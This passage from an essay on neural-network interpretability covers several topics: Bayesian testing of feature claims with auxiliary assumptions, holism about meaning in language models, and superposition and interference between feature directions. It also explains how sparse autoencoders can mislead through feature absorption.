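|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.0063 |
| H false, A true | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.1620 |
| H true, A false | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.0210 |
| H false, A false | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.0090 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1983 |

By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of H is the share of the total that comes from the cases where H is true: (0.0063 + 0.0210) / 0.1983, or about 0.14. For A, it is (0.0063 + 0.1620) / 0.1983, or about 0.85. The researcher should now think the claim is probably false and remain fairly confident in the auxiliaries.

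If A had a probability of only 0.50 beforehand and everything else were the same, the failed result would lower H to about 0.45 and A to about 0.38. The researcher would learn much less about the claim and should suspect the experiment even more than in the first case. If A had been certain, H would have fallen to 0.04, fairly close to the 0.14 in the first case. A researcher can therefore test a claim almost on its own when there are strong, independent reasons to accept its auxiliaries.

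This condition is hard to meet when there are several auxiliaries. If the four are independent and each has a probability of 0.84, the chance that all are true is only about 0.50. For that chance to reach 0.90, each would need a probability of about 0.97.

Several weak tests can make up for the lack of one strong test if they rely on different auxiliaries. Suppose the researcher runs a second experiment, with a new set of auxiliaries that also has a probability of 0.50 and is independent of the first. If this experiment fails too, the probability of H falls from 0.45 to about 0.22, and a third failure of the same kind lowers it to about 0.09. A repeat of the original ablation would provide weaker evidence, because the same mistake could make it fail again.

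Mayo objects that this approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to justify the probabilities. The objection has force here, because a researcher attached to the claim could protect it by choosing a low probability for A. But some of the probabilities could be estimated by experiment, for instance by building small networks in which the direction for plurals is known and counting how often the ablation fails. These frequencies would apply to a large language model only to the extent that the small networks resembled it.

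The assumption that H and A are independent may be harder to defend. Suppose the researcher's only evidence for having found the right direction is that a classifier could use it to identify plural subjects. The same evidence then supports both H and A₁. If the sentences with plural subjects were also longer on average, the classifier may have picked up their length instead, and that mistake would undermine both H and A₁.

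### Claims with several parts

Boge argues in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025) that a form of holism affects a single scientific theory even before auxiliary assumptions are added. A general theory usually makes several statements at once, and it may be impossible to support one without supporting the whole theory. For example, Maxwell's equations imply that certain fields exist and describe how they are related. Knowing only that the fields exist gives no reason to expect one measurement over another, and the relations yield no predictions unless we also say something about what they relate. Boge makes the same point about plate tectonics, since the evidence for the plates comes from how they move.

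This limits how much support the whole theory can have. If a theory h implies a statement c, then h can never be more probable than c. So if c has a probability of 0.30 and no evidence raises it, the probability of h will stay at or below 0.30 however many of its predictions succeed. Evidence for h would also have to be evidence for c, and Boge gives necessary conditions for this. First, c must be necessary for the theory to make the evidence probable. It must also not be so flexible that one could have adjusted it to fit any result. Finally, there must be no rival theory without c that the evidence supports at least as strongly. Boge argues that in the history of science there usually was such a rival, although scientists often had not thought of it yet. The evidence could also be misleading. Two eighteenth-century naturalists, Needham and Buffon, saw bacteria moving in boiled and sealed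 gravy and concluded that life had arisen spontaneously. The motion is now thought to have been due to the impact of molecules.

Some philosophers reply that we should believe the parts of a theory that survive when a new theory replaces it. Boge objects that this treats a part's survival as evidence for it, even though survival is a fact about the history of theories and not an observation that the part predicts. Whether such facts can confirm anything is controversial. Curve detectors have survived a change of method in a somewhat similar way, since Olah and colleagues found them by studying single neurons and Gorton found them by studying combinations of neurons. But the case for them is stronger than for the parts Boge discusses, because Gorton also made new measurements.

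Boge is writing about general theories of nature, and allows that the argument might not apply to a hypothesis about one particular set of phenomena. The statement that 3b:379 fires at curves is probably such a hypothesis. The argument is more likely to apply to the claim about plurals, which combines three claims about the model: that it represents a property, where it represents it, and what it uses it for. The first of these, that the model represents plurals somewhere, is not enough to predict the result of any particular ablation.

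It is also easy to find a rival claim. The direction might represent whether a noun ends in "s", and results from sentences with only regular nouns, such as "keys" and "tables", would support that claim just as well. The researcher could tell the two apart by testing "children", which is plural but does not end in "s", and "bus", which ends in "s" but is singular. Physicists sometimes wait decades for an experiment that can decide between two theories, whereas someone studying a language model can write new sentences in an afternoon. The argument from underdetermination (the idea that the evidence leaves several theories open) is therefore weaker here, at least for rivals that someone has already thought of.

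Some rival hypotheses may predict the same results on every test currently available. Joshi and colleagues call a set of such hypotheses an equivalence class and compare them to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Until researchers have a test that distinguishes the hypotheses, they can support the class as a whole but cannot choose between its members.

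### Does a feature's meaning depend on other features?

So far, the question has been whether anyone can find out that a direction represents plurals without relying on other claims. Semantic holism is about what makes it true that the direction represents plurals. It is the thesis that an item's relations to many or all of the other items in the system determine what it means.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that holism makes meaning too unstable. If the meaning of every word depended on all the others, two people who used one word differently would mean something different by every word, and could never strictly agree or disagree about anything. Similarly, if the meaning of every direction in a network depended on all the other directions, a little more training could change them all, and a correct claim about plurals would be out of date even if nothing relevant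 to plurals had changed. A holist may reply that the meanings would still be very similar, but Fodor and Lepore denied that holists had a satisfactory account of similarity of meaning.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a version of this reply based on how language models represent words. A model assigns each word a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to be close together, so distance can be used to measure similarity. Fodor and Lepore had an answer to this too. Two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, and distance within a space does not give us a way to compare the two spaces. Grindrod replies that we can compare a word's nearest neighbours. If the five words closest to "king" in one model are "queen", "prince", "monarch", "throne"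 and "ruler", and four of them are also among the closest five in another model, then "king" has a similar meaning in both. The two spaces do not need to have the same dimensions, or even the same number of them.

The comparison works because both models have the word "queen", whose spelling shows which items correspond. Latents have no shared names, so to compare a latent's neighbours in two autoencoders, a researcher first has to match them, for instance by checking whether they are active on the same text. This identifies latents by their relation to inputs, not to other latents. For latents, the reply therefore depends on a kind of evidence that a holist about meaning would not regard as basic.

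Grindrod mainly asks whether sparse autoencoders undermine the holistic picture. They might seem to show that a word's meaning is made up of simpler meanings, so that "king" would combine features such as masculine, royal and leader. In the phrase "toy lion", the model might remove the feature for ferocity from "lion" and add one for cuddliness. If so, words would get their meanings from these components, and the distances between words would only be a consequence.

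An autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up the contributions of its latents, but Grindrod argues that this does not make the latents parts of a meaning. Someone who printed each English word on a sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips could rebuild many words from the same strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. The fact that many latents are interpretable is better evidence, so he looks at what they respond to.

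Grindrod begins with an example that should favour the opposing view, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents in Anthropic's small autoencoder were noticeably active on it. The most active responded to forms of "grow", and the others to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs connected with the body. The first contains most of the word's meaning, which leaves little for the others to add. He also sampled 25 latents at random from five layers of Gemma 2, an earlier version of the Google model that Karne studied. Their labels included "references to salt in various contexts", air conditioning systems, and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. These do not look like basic elements that make up other meanings. Larger autoencoders, some with up to 34 million latents, have far more latents than a language has words,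 and tend to make finer distinctions instead of finding more basic ones.

From this, Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning on the same level as words, and that they can belong to the same network of similarities. He adds the condition that the features must be countable. Features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two of them. If every direction had a meaning, there would be infinitely many features, and he doubts that one could describe them as a network of separate points. But he does not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so he thinks that the features are countable and that the holistic picture still holds.

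Grindrod's case against treating latents as the building blocks of word meanings is persuasive, though it depends on current autoencoders, and a better method might find more basic units. His step from there to holism is weaker. Latents could instead have their meanings independently of one another, as atomism holds, and Grindrod remarks that the way researchers train and label autoencoders seems to suggest this. An atomist can accept that latents with similar labels are often close together. Two thermometers in the same room show similar temperatures because each responds to the air around it, and neither gets its meaning from the other. An argument for holism would have to give a reason to think that the distances between latents help determine what they mean. Grindrod claims only to describe the picture of meaning that language models suggest, not to show that meaning really works this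 way.

The condition also needs to be stronger than countability. Fractions are countable, but there is always another fraction between any two, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour. A method that compares nearest neighbours needs gaps between features. Such gaps are plausible for salt and air conditioning, but less so for curves. There could be a detector for an orientation between those of two neighbouring curve detectors, and Gorton found such detectors. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous, so the condition may hold for some parts of a network and not others.

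### Meaning from information and use

On other accounts, a unit gets its meaning from what it does rather than from its position among other units. Harding's criteria, for example, concern information, use and the possibility of error. A direction that carried information about plurals and helped the model choose verbs could then represent plurals whatever the model's other directions meant. Its meaning would still depend on the parts of the network that use it, which are a much smaller group than all the other features.

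Williams and colleagues describe Harding's objection to iterative null space projection, a method for testing whether a model uses a property. A researcher trains a classifier to detect the property, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this until classifiers can no longer detect the property. Harding argues that a change in the model's behaviour afterwards does not show that the model was using the property, because the method cannot distinguish that property from others correlated with it. For example, removing every trace of plurals might also remove the information about whether the noun ends in "s".

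Another family of theories is closer to holism. In these theories, according to Williams and colleagues, internal states represent things because the relations between the states match the relations between the things. Suppose a model has seven activation patterns arranged in a ring in the order of the days of the week. One pattern might represent Tuesday because it comes between the patterns for Monday and Wednesday. It could not represent Tuesday without the rest of the ring, although it might not depend on anything outside the ring.

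### Why the two kinds of holism are separate

If Harding's account is correct, semantic holism is false, because a direction can represent plurals regardless of what most other directions mean. But a researcher using ablation to confirm this would still have to assume that the activations were normal and that no other part of the network compensated. Confirmation holism could therefore be true even if semantic holism is false.

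Claims about meaning could be testable one at a time even if a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Suppose that the meaning of "king" in a language model consists in such relations. To check whether "king" has a similar meaning in two models, a researcher could use each model's weights to calculate the distances between "king" and other words, then compare the two lists of nearest neighbours. This would require no ablation and no assumptions about compensation. Quine would point out that the researcher still relies on arithmetic and on the computer, but nobody would blame either of these if the lists differed.

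A well-known argument combines the thesis that statements can be confirmed only in groups with the verification theory of meaning, which Quine describes as the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of confirming or disconfirming it. If both were right, statements would also have their meanings only in groups. But this conclusion is about statements, including the researcher's statement that a direction represents plurals. It does not follow that what the direction itself represents depends on the other directions in the network.

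## What does superposition do to a test of one feature?

One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues examined images optimised to make it fire, they saw the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no sign of a property that cats and cars share. So the input claim that car fronts activate 4e:55 is true, but the exclusivity claim that nothing else does is false.

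Neurons like this, called polysemantic neurons, make circuits hard to study. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the same weight serves every pairing of their meanings. Olah and colleagues describe this as effectively 25 connections that "can't be considered individually". If a researcher deleted the weight to test whether car fronts help the second neuron detect roads, they would delete the other 24 connections too. Even if they showed the network only pictures of cars, so that only one of the first neuron's meanings was present, they couldn't tell from the second neuron's activation which of its five meanings the weight was serving.

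Superposition is one possible explanation for why a neuron is polysemantic. A network in superposition stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features must share neurons. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

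Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with two neurons and two features. The features' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so both neurons respond to both features. Measuring along the features' directions would still recover each feature perfectly. The paper also reviews experiments with networks that had enough neurons to give every feature its own. Some neurons still ended up responding to several features, because the random starting weights favoured this and training did not undo it.

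In these cases the researcher has only chosen the wrong units and can test each feature separately after finding the right directions. But if the features are in superposition, even the right directions interfere with one another.

### Interference between directions

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and represents n features. Feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. If the layer's activations x are the sum of the features' contributions, then

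x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The reading of feature j is the number that its direction assigns to these activations:

wⱼ·x = fⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ).

The first term is the value the researcher wants. The second is interference, which depends on the other features present and on the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ between their directions and this one. The overlap is 0 if two directions are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so when n is greater than d, some overlaps must be nonzero.

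The simplest symmetrical case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The readings below are for features with a value of 1 when present:

| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 2, after removing direction 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
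| 1 and 2, after removing direction 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

When features 1 and 2 are both present, the reading for each is half its true value, and the reading for feature 3, which is absent, is −1. When all three are present, their contributions cancel and the activations are the same as when no features are present, so no method of reading the activations could tell these two cases apart.

The last two rows show an ablation. To remove direction 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it, which leaves x − (w₁·x)w₁. If only feature 2 is present, then x = w₂ and the reading of feature 1 is −0.5, so the subtraction leaves w₂ + 0.5w₁. Ablating feature 1, which was absent, therefore lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75.

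Suppose feature 1 is a plural subject and feature 2 is the past tense. In a sentence with a singular subject, ablating the plural direction would weaken the past-tense reading by a quarter. If the model then chose the wrong verb, the researcher might take this as evidence that the model uses the plural direction. In a sentence with a plural subject, the same ablation would strengthen the past-tense reading from 0.5 to 0.75. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that without superposition, researchers could find features one at a time and remove each one to make the next easier to find. With superposition, they cannot simply remove a direction, even if they know that it belongs to a feature.

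A network can avoid some of this interference if a later neuron outputs zero whenever its reading is negative. The readings in the first row then become 0, 1 and 0, which are exactly right. A researcher's test may not discard negative readings in this way. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in one dimension, in opposite directions, so that the activation is f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either present or absent, independently of the other. A reading that discards negative values recovers both features unless they occur together, so it is almost perfect when they are rare. But a linear classifier, which can only multiply the activation by a number and add a constant, cannot account for more than half of the variation in either feature. A poor result from such a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

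### Toy models of superposition

The triangle shows that a network could store extra features this way, but not that training would lead it to do so. To find out whether it would, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on features they had invented, so they knew the right answer. Each input was a list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it, replacing negative results with zero.

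In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of them in opposite directions. In another experiment, five equally important features shared two dimensions, and each was present 5 per cent of the time. The network arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

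A network that did not replace negative results with zero never stored extra features. In a pentagon, a feature with a value of 1 gives a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The network can replace the negative readings with zero without doing any harm. To reduce the positive ones, it subtracts a small amount from every reading and makes the directions slightly longer to compensate. The remaining interference does less harm than ignoring three of the features would, as long as several features are rarely present at once.

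Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to calculate the absolute value of each feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, some neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for one or more others. The strongest activations of such a neuron would come almost entirely from its main feature, and the weaker ones from a mixture. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in language model neurons. If superposition is the reason, a test that uses only the strongest activations can support an input claim but provides little evidence about exclusivity.

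Elhage and colleagues used toy models to show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. They thought it would probably occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure that its geometry would be the same, and suspected that shapes such as the pentagon were partly peculiar to their set-up.

### When a researcher can ignore the other features

A large layer has room for directions with overlaps much closer to zero than −0.5. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap of about ±1/√d. Suppose k other features are present, each with a value of 1 and a random direction. Each adds interference with a variance of about 1/d, so the total has a variance of about k/d and a typical size of √(k/d). With 20 other features and 1,000 dimensions, the typical size is about 0.14.

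The reading will then be about 1 when the feature is present and about 0 when it is absent, give or take 0.14. The researcher can usually tell which is the case without knowing what the other 20 features are. They need to know only that the interference is small. They can test this auxiliary assumption without interpreting the rest of the layer, by taking readings along random directions on the same inputs, which should also vary by about 0.14.

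The calculation would come out nearly the same however well the network arranged its directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − d)/d for the sum of the squared overlaps among n features in d dimensions. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap must be at least 0.0315, and random directions give 0.0316.

The interference stays small because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the 100,000 features is present on one input in 5,000, about 20 will be present at a time. If each were present on one input in 100, there would be about 1,000, and the interference would be as large as the feature the researcher was trying to read. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) describes interference between features that are active at the same time as "quadratically rare",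 because the chance that two are both active is roughly the square of the chance for one. This is true of any particular pair, which would occur together on one input in 25 million if each feature were present on one in 5,000. But nearly every input would contain about 20 features, so a small amount of interference would almost always be present.

This small amount can matter when the feature being tested is rare. Suppose the researcher counts the feature as active whenever its reading is above 0.5. Interference alone would exceed 0.5 on about one input in 5,000, which is also how often the feature is present, so about half of the apparent activations would be false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would leave about one false activation for every 500 genuine ones and miss fewer than 2 per cent of the genuine ones. An input claim based on strong activations would therefore hold almost unchanged,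 but the weak activations would seem to refute an exclusivity claim even if the direction belonged to a single feature.

The figure of 0.14 is also only typical. If all 20 overlaps had their usual size but the same sign, they would add up to 0.63 instead of mostly cancelling. Shi and colleagues report a theorem that if a single linear reading must be accurate for every possible combination of k features, the number of dimensions the network needs grows almost as fast as k². The total number of features is much less of a constraint. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that this total can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few features are active at once. To establish an exclusivity claim, a researcher has to consider the worst combinations as well as the typical ones. Someone who wants to mislead a network can deliberately look for the worst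 ones. In the toy models, vulnerability to small adversarial changes in the input more than tripled as superposition developed.

The estimate also assumes that the features present on an input have unrelated directions, but in the toy models, the directions depended on which features occurred together. Features that tended to occur together had nearly perpendicular directions if the network had room. Features that never occurred together were more likely to share a dimension, often in opposite directions. If real networks do the same, tests on ordinary inputs are more reliable than estimated, because the features most likely to be present together interfere least.

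Superposition would make interventions less reliable. A researcher who adds the car feature to the activations for a picture of a dog combines two features that the network may have stored on overlapping directions because they rarely occur together. The experiment could then produce interference that hardly ever occurs when the network runs normally. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to ignore superposition when they study a narrow range of inputs, but warn that this would not support claims about how the network behaves in general.

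The size of an intervention matters too. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper limit on how much the effect of changing one feature can differ from that of an ideal, isolated change. One part of the limit is proportional to the squared size of the change times the sum of the squared overlaps with the other features, so doubling the change quadruples this part. The actual side effects may be smaller than the limit, but the way it grows is a reason to be careful with experiments that raise an activation far above its normal range to get a visible effect.

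### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A unit can also appear to have several meanings because of the data used to test it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among about 164,000 questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the most activating were sentences that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and described an event. In a collection of novels, the most activating passages described people taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear interpretation.

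The researchers repeated this with other neurons and four datasets. Annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the most activating ones or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the groups of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of the groups of randomly selected sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Directions chosen at random did as well as neurons, with a pattern in 82 per cent of groups.

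Superposition could produce this result. If a direction overlapped with features for songs, dates and pockets, it would respond to whichever of them a dataset contained. But Bolukbasi and colleagues offer an explanation without superposition. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and sentences from the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of activation space. The sentences from one dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore probably close to one another, and so have something in common. This would also explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since some annotators found them much more readily than others.

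Some directions did behave consistently. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend in all four datasets, but if the trends were due to chance and the datasets were independent, the rate would be about one pair in 13 million.

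Bolukbasi and colleagues tested neuron 221 in BERT on more data and found that the label "questions about songs" was too narrow. They did not need to know what any other neuron represented.

### How much superposition do language models have?

Without a complete list of a large language model's features, nobody can directly count how many it stores per dimension. *Representational Capacity* (2026) instead argues from the number researchers have found. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. If all of these are separate features of the model, some of their directions must overlap. But the researchers extracted them with a sparse autoencoder and chose its number of latents in advance, so the count may not reflect the model. *Representational Capacity* also concludes that the directions must be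 nearly perpendicular, which does not follow, because millions of directions could form tight clusters. Interference within a cluster would then be much greater than the estimate for random directions.

Miller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents on activations from the version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. They penalised some of the autoencoders for overlap between the latents' directions. The overlap was greatest without the penalty, so the latents do not seem to become perpendicular on their own. This is not a direct measurement of the language model, because the autoencoder may produce the overlap itself, for instance by using several latents for one feature.

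Other measurements are hard to compare. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a mean interference score of 0.58 for Mamba, a language model with a different design from GPT-2, and calls this mild superposition. In the triangle, an overlap of 0.5 was enough to halve a reading, but the paper uses its own score, which may not measure the same thing. Shi and colleagues propose counting how many features per dimension one can read accurately at the same time. More than one would show superposition. However, researchers would need to know a language model's features before they could apply this method to it.

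Some researchers doubt that the overlap is mainly interference. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use overlapping directions to represent relations between features, and finds evidence of this in a fairly small set of features with human ratings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that forcing such directions to be perpendicular might distort the concepts they represent.

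Suppose the directions for "expensive" and "luxurious" overlap, so strengthening the first also strengthens the second. If the overlap exists only because the model was short of dimensions, the change in "luxurious" is a side effect that the researcher should try to remove. But if the model uses the overlap to represent the fact that luxurious things tend to be expensive, removing the overlap would change what the model represents about price. The measurements would be the same in both cases, so the researcher would need to know something about how the model uses the relation between the two features to decide whether the experiment had isolated "expensive".

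### Which connections are real?

Superposition affects claims about both features and the connections between them. Suppose a network stores three features in the triangular arrangement and a later layer only has to read them out. The connection from each feature to its own reading is 1, and the connection to each of the other two readings is −0.5. Three of the nine connections read out the features, and the other six exist only because the features' directions overlap.

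Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call connections of the second kind interference weights. These affect the network's activations and may be one reason networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but they don't help the network with its task and often slightly hurt its performance. So a researcher could correctly identify two features, find a strong connection between them, and still be wrong to include that connection in an account of the mechanism.

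In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the researchers reproduced signs of interference that Anthropic had seen in the one-layer language model with the Arabic-script latent. When they trained a second copy of the toy model from a different random starting point, the useful connections were strongly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests that researchers could check a connection by seeing whether it also appears in a second network, provided they can find the same features there.

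The easier method of discarding all the weak connections fails in a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, because useful connections and interference weights have overlapping ranges of strength. In the one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits) also has some useful connections that are no stronger than some of the interference.

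Olah, Turner and Conerly discuss two more principled ways to separate real connections from interference. One is to compare each connection with the one the network would have if every feature had its own dimension, and to treat the difference as interference. Whether a connection is real then depends on a much larger, imaginary network. The other is to delete a connection and measure how much worse the network becomes at its task. If it does not get worse, the connection is interference.

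The second definition lets researchers test one connection at a time, but only if they have already identified the two features correctly, and the result holds only while the rest of the network stays the same. The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They expect that researchers could apply either definition to a small number of connections in a real model, but not to all of them, because two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion connections between them.

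## Can other units of description make features separately testable?

A researcher who finds that neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars can look for a different set of units that each have only one meaning, and test a label for each. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried the latents of sparse autoencoders. But one training process produces all of an autoencoder's latents, so a claim about one latent may depend on the others in a new way.

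### How a sparse autoencoder finds its latents

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations x of one layer. Its first half, the encoder, calculates an activation for each latent:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and bᵢ is a constant. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the layer's activations by adding up a contribution from each latent:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

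where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and c is another constant. The number of latents, m, is usually many times the number of dimensions in the layer. Training adjusts all the directions and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, as Grindrod explains, the autoencoder could learn to copy its input. Training usually also keeps every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving all its activations and doubling the length of its decoder directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest activations on each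 input, setting the rest to zero.

The loss does not measure whether a latent is interpretable or whether the network uses it. It also does not score latents one by one. If rᵢ is the part of x that the constant c and all the latents except i leave unexplained, the reconstruction error can be written as

‖rᵢ − fᵢdᵢ‖².

So training fits latent i to whatever the other latents don't reconstruct. If a researcher removed some of the others and trained the autoencoder further, latent i might come to reconstruct part of what they had reconstructed.

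Researchers can still test an input claim after training, despite this dependence. In an autoencoder of the first kind, a latent's activation depends only on x and on the latent's own encoder direction and constant, so deleting every other latent would not change it. In a TopK autoencoder, it also depends on the other latents, because only the k largest activations are kept. If k is 2 and three latents would have activations of 5, 4 and 3, the third is set to zero, although it would have fired on an input that lacked whatever activates the first. When a latent doesn't fire on a token that the claim says should activate it, the reason may therefore be only that other latents were more active.

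The harder claim to test is that the latent matches a feature of the network.

### A latent that is silent on the word "short"

Suppose a language model represents both the word it is reading and that word's first letter. Whenever it represents the word "short", it also represents the first letter S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that a sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder toward representing such pairs of features misleadingly.

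Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "is the word 'short'". Suppose u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has a value of 1 when present. The word "sand" then gives the activations u, and "short" gives u + v. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature would rebuild both words perfectly. It could rebuild them equally well if the second latent's decoder direction were (u + v)/√2, which combines the two features. The first latent would then need an encoder direction of u − v, so that it fires on "sand" but not on "short".

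| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, "sand" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate latents, "short" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Merged latent, "sand" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged latent, "short" | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two solutions have the same reconstruction error and the same number of latents, but the merged one has a smaller penalty whenever "short" appears. Training can also reach it gradually. If the second latent takes over only half of the "starts with S" direction, the total for "short" is 1.62, and it keeps falling as the share increases. (Chanin and colleagues prove the result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, in which case the total falls from 2 to 1.)

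They call this feature absorption. To test whether training produces it, they built a toy data set with four features along perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

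They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word, after giving it a few examples, and trained a linear classifier to predict that letter from the model's activations. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the classifier detected the initial S and the model could name the letter. Another latent, 1085, fired on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens.

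Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity (the overlap between two directions of length 1) of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, only about a fifth of the figure for 6510. But 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as 6510 was on other words, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents active on "short", 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After they removed the classifier's direction from 1085, ablating 1085 no longer had a significant effect.

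The label "starts with S" wrongly predicts that latent 6510 will activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues count this as a loss of recall because they treat the latent as the predictor. A researcher could discover the failure by testing 6510 alone, but could not explain it without finding latent 1085. They could also easily conclude, wrongly, that the model failed to detect the first letter of "short" because 6510 does not activate.

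Ablating latent 6510 would be even more misleading. The latent is already at zero on "short", so ablating it there would have no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the model does not use first letters to spell this word. The same could happen in the experiment on plurals. If an autoencoder had one latent for plural subjects and another for the word "keys", the second might absorb the plural direction, because "keys" is always plural. Ablating the first would then leave the verb after "The keys on the table" unchanged, and the researcher would not know that they had ablated the wrong direction.

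Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the common feature vary a little in the toy data, its latent had an activation of 1 when the feature appeared alone at full strength, but only 0.22 when the rarer feature was also present. At three quarters of full strength, the latent did not fire alongside the rarer feature at all. Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy between the features either. When the rarer feature occurred by itself 5 per cent of the time, the activation of the common feature's latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. So a weak activation that might look like noise or interference can also occur because another latent partly represents the same feature.

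Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of autoencoders, including some TopK autoencoders, and found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tried. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their measure probably underestimates its frequency, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. However, first letters may be especially prone to absorption, because every word in the vocabulary has a first letter that never changes. The result does not show how often labels for topics or sentiments fail for this reason.

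### The number of latents

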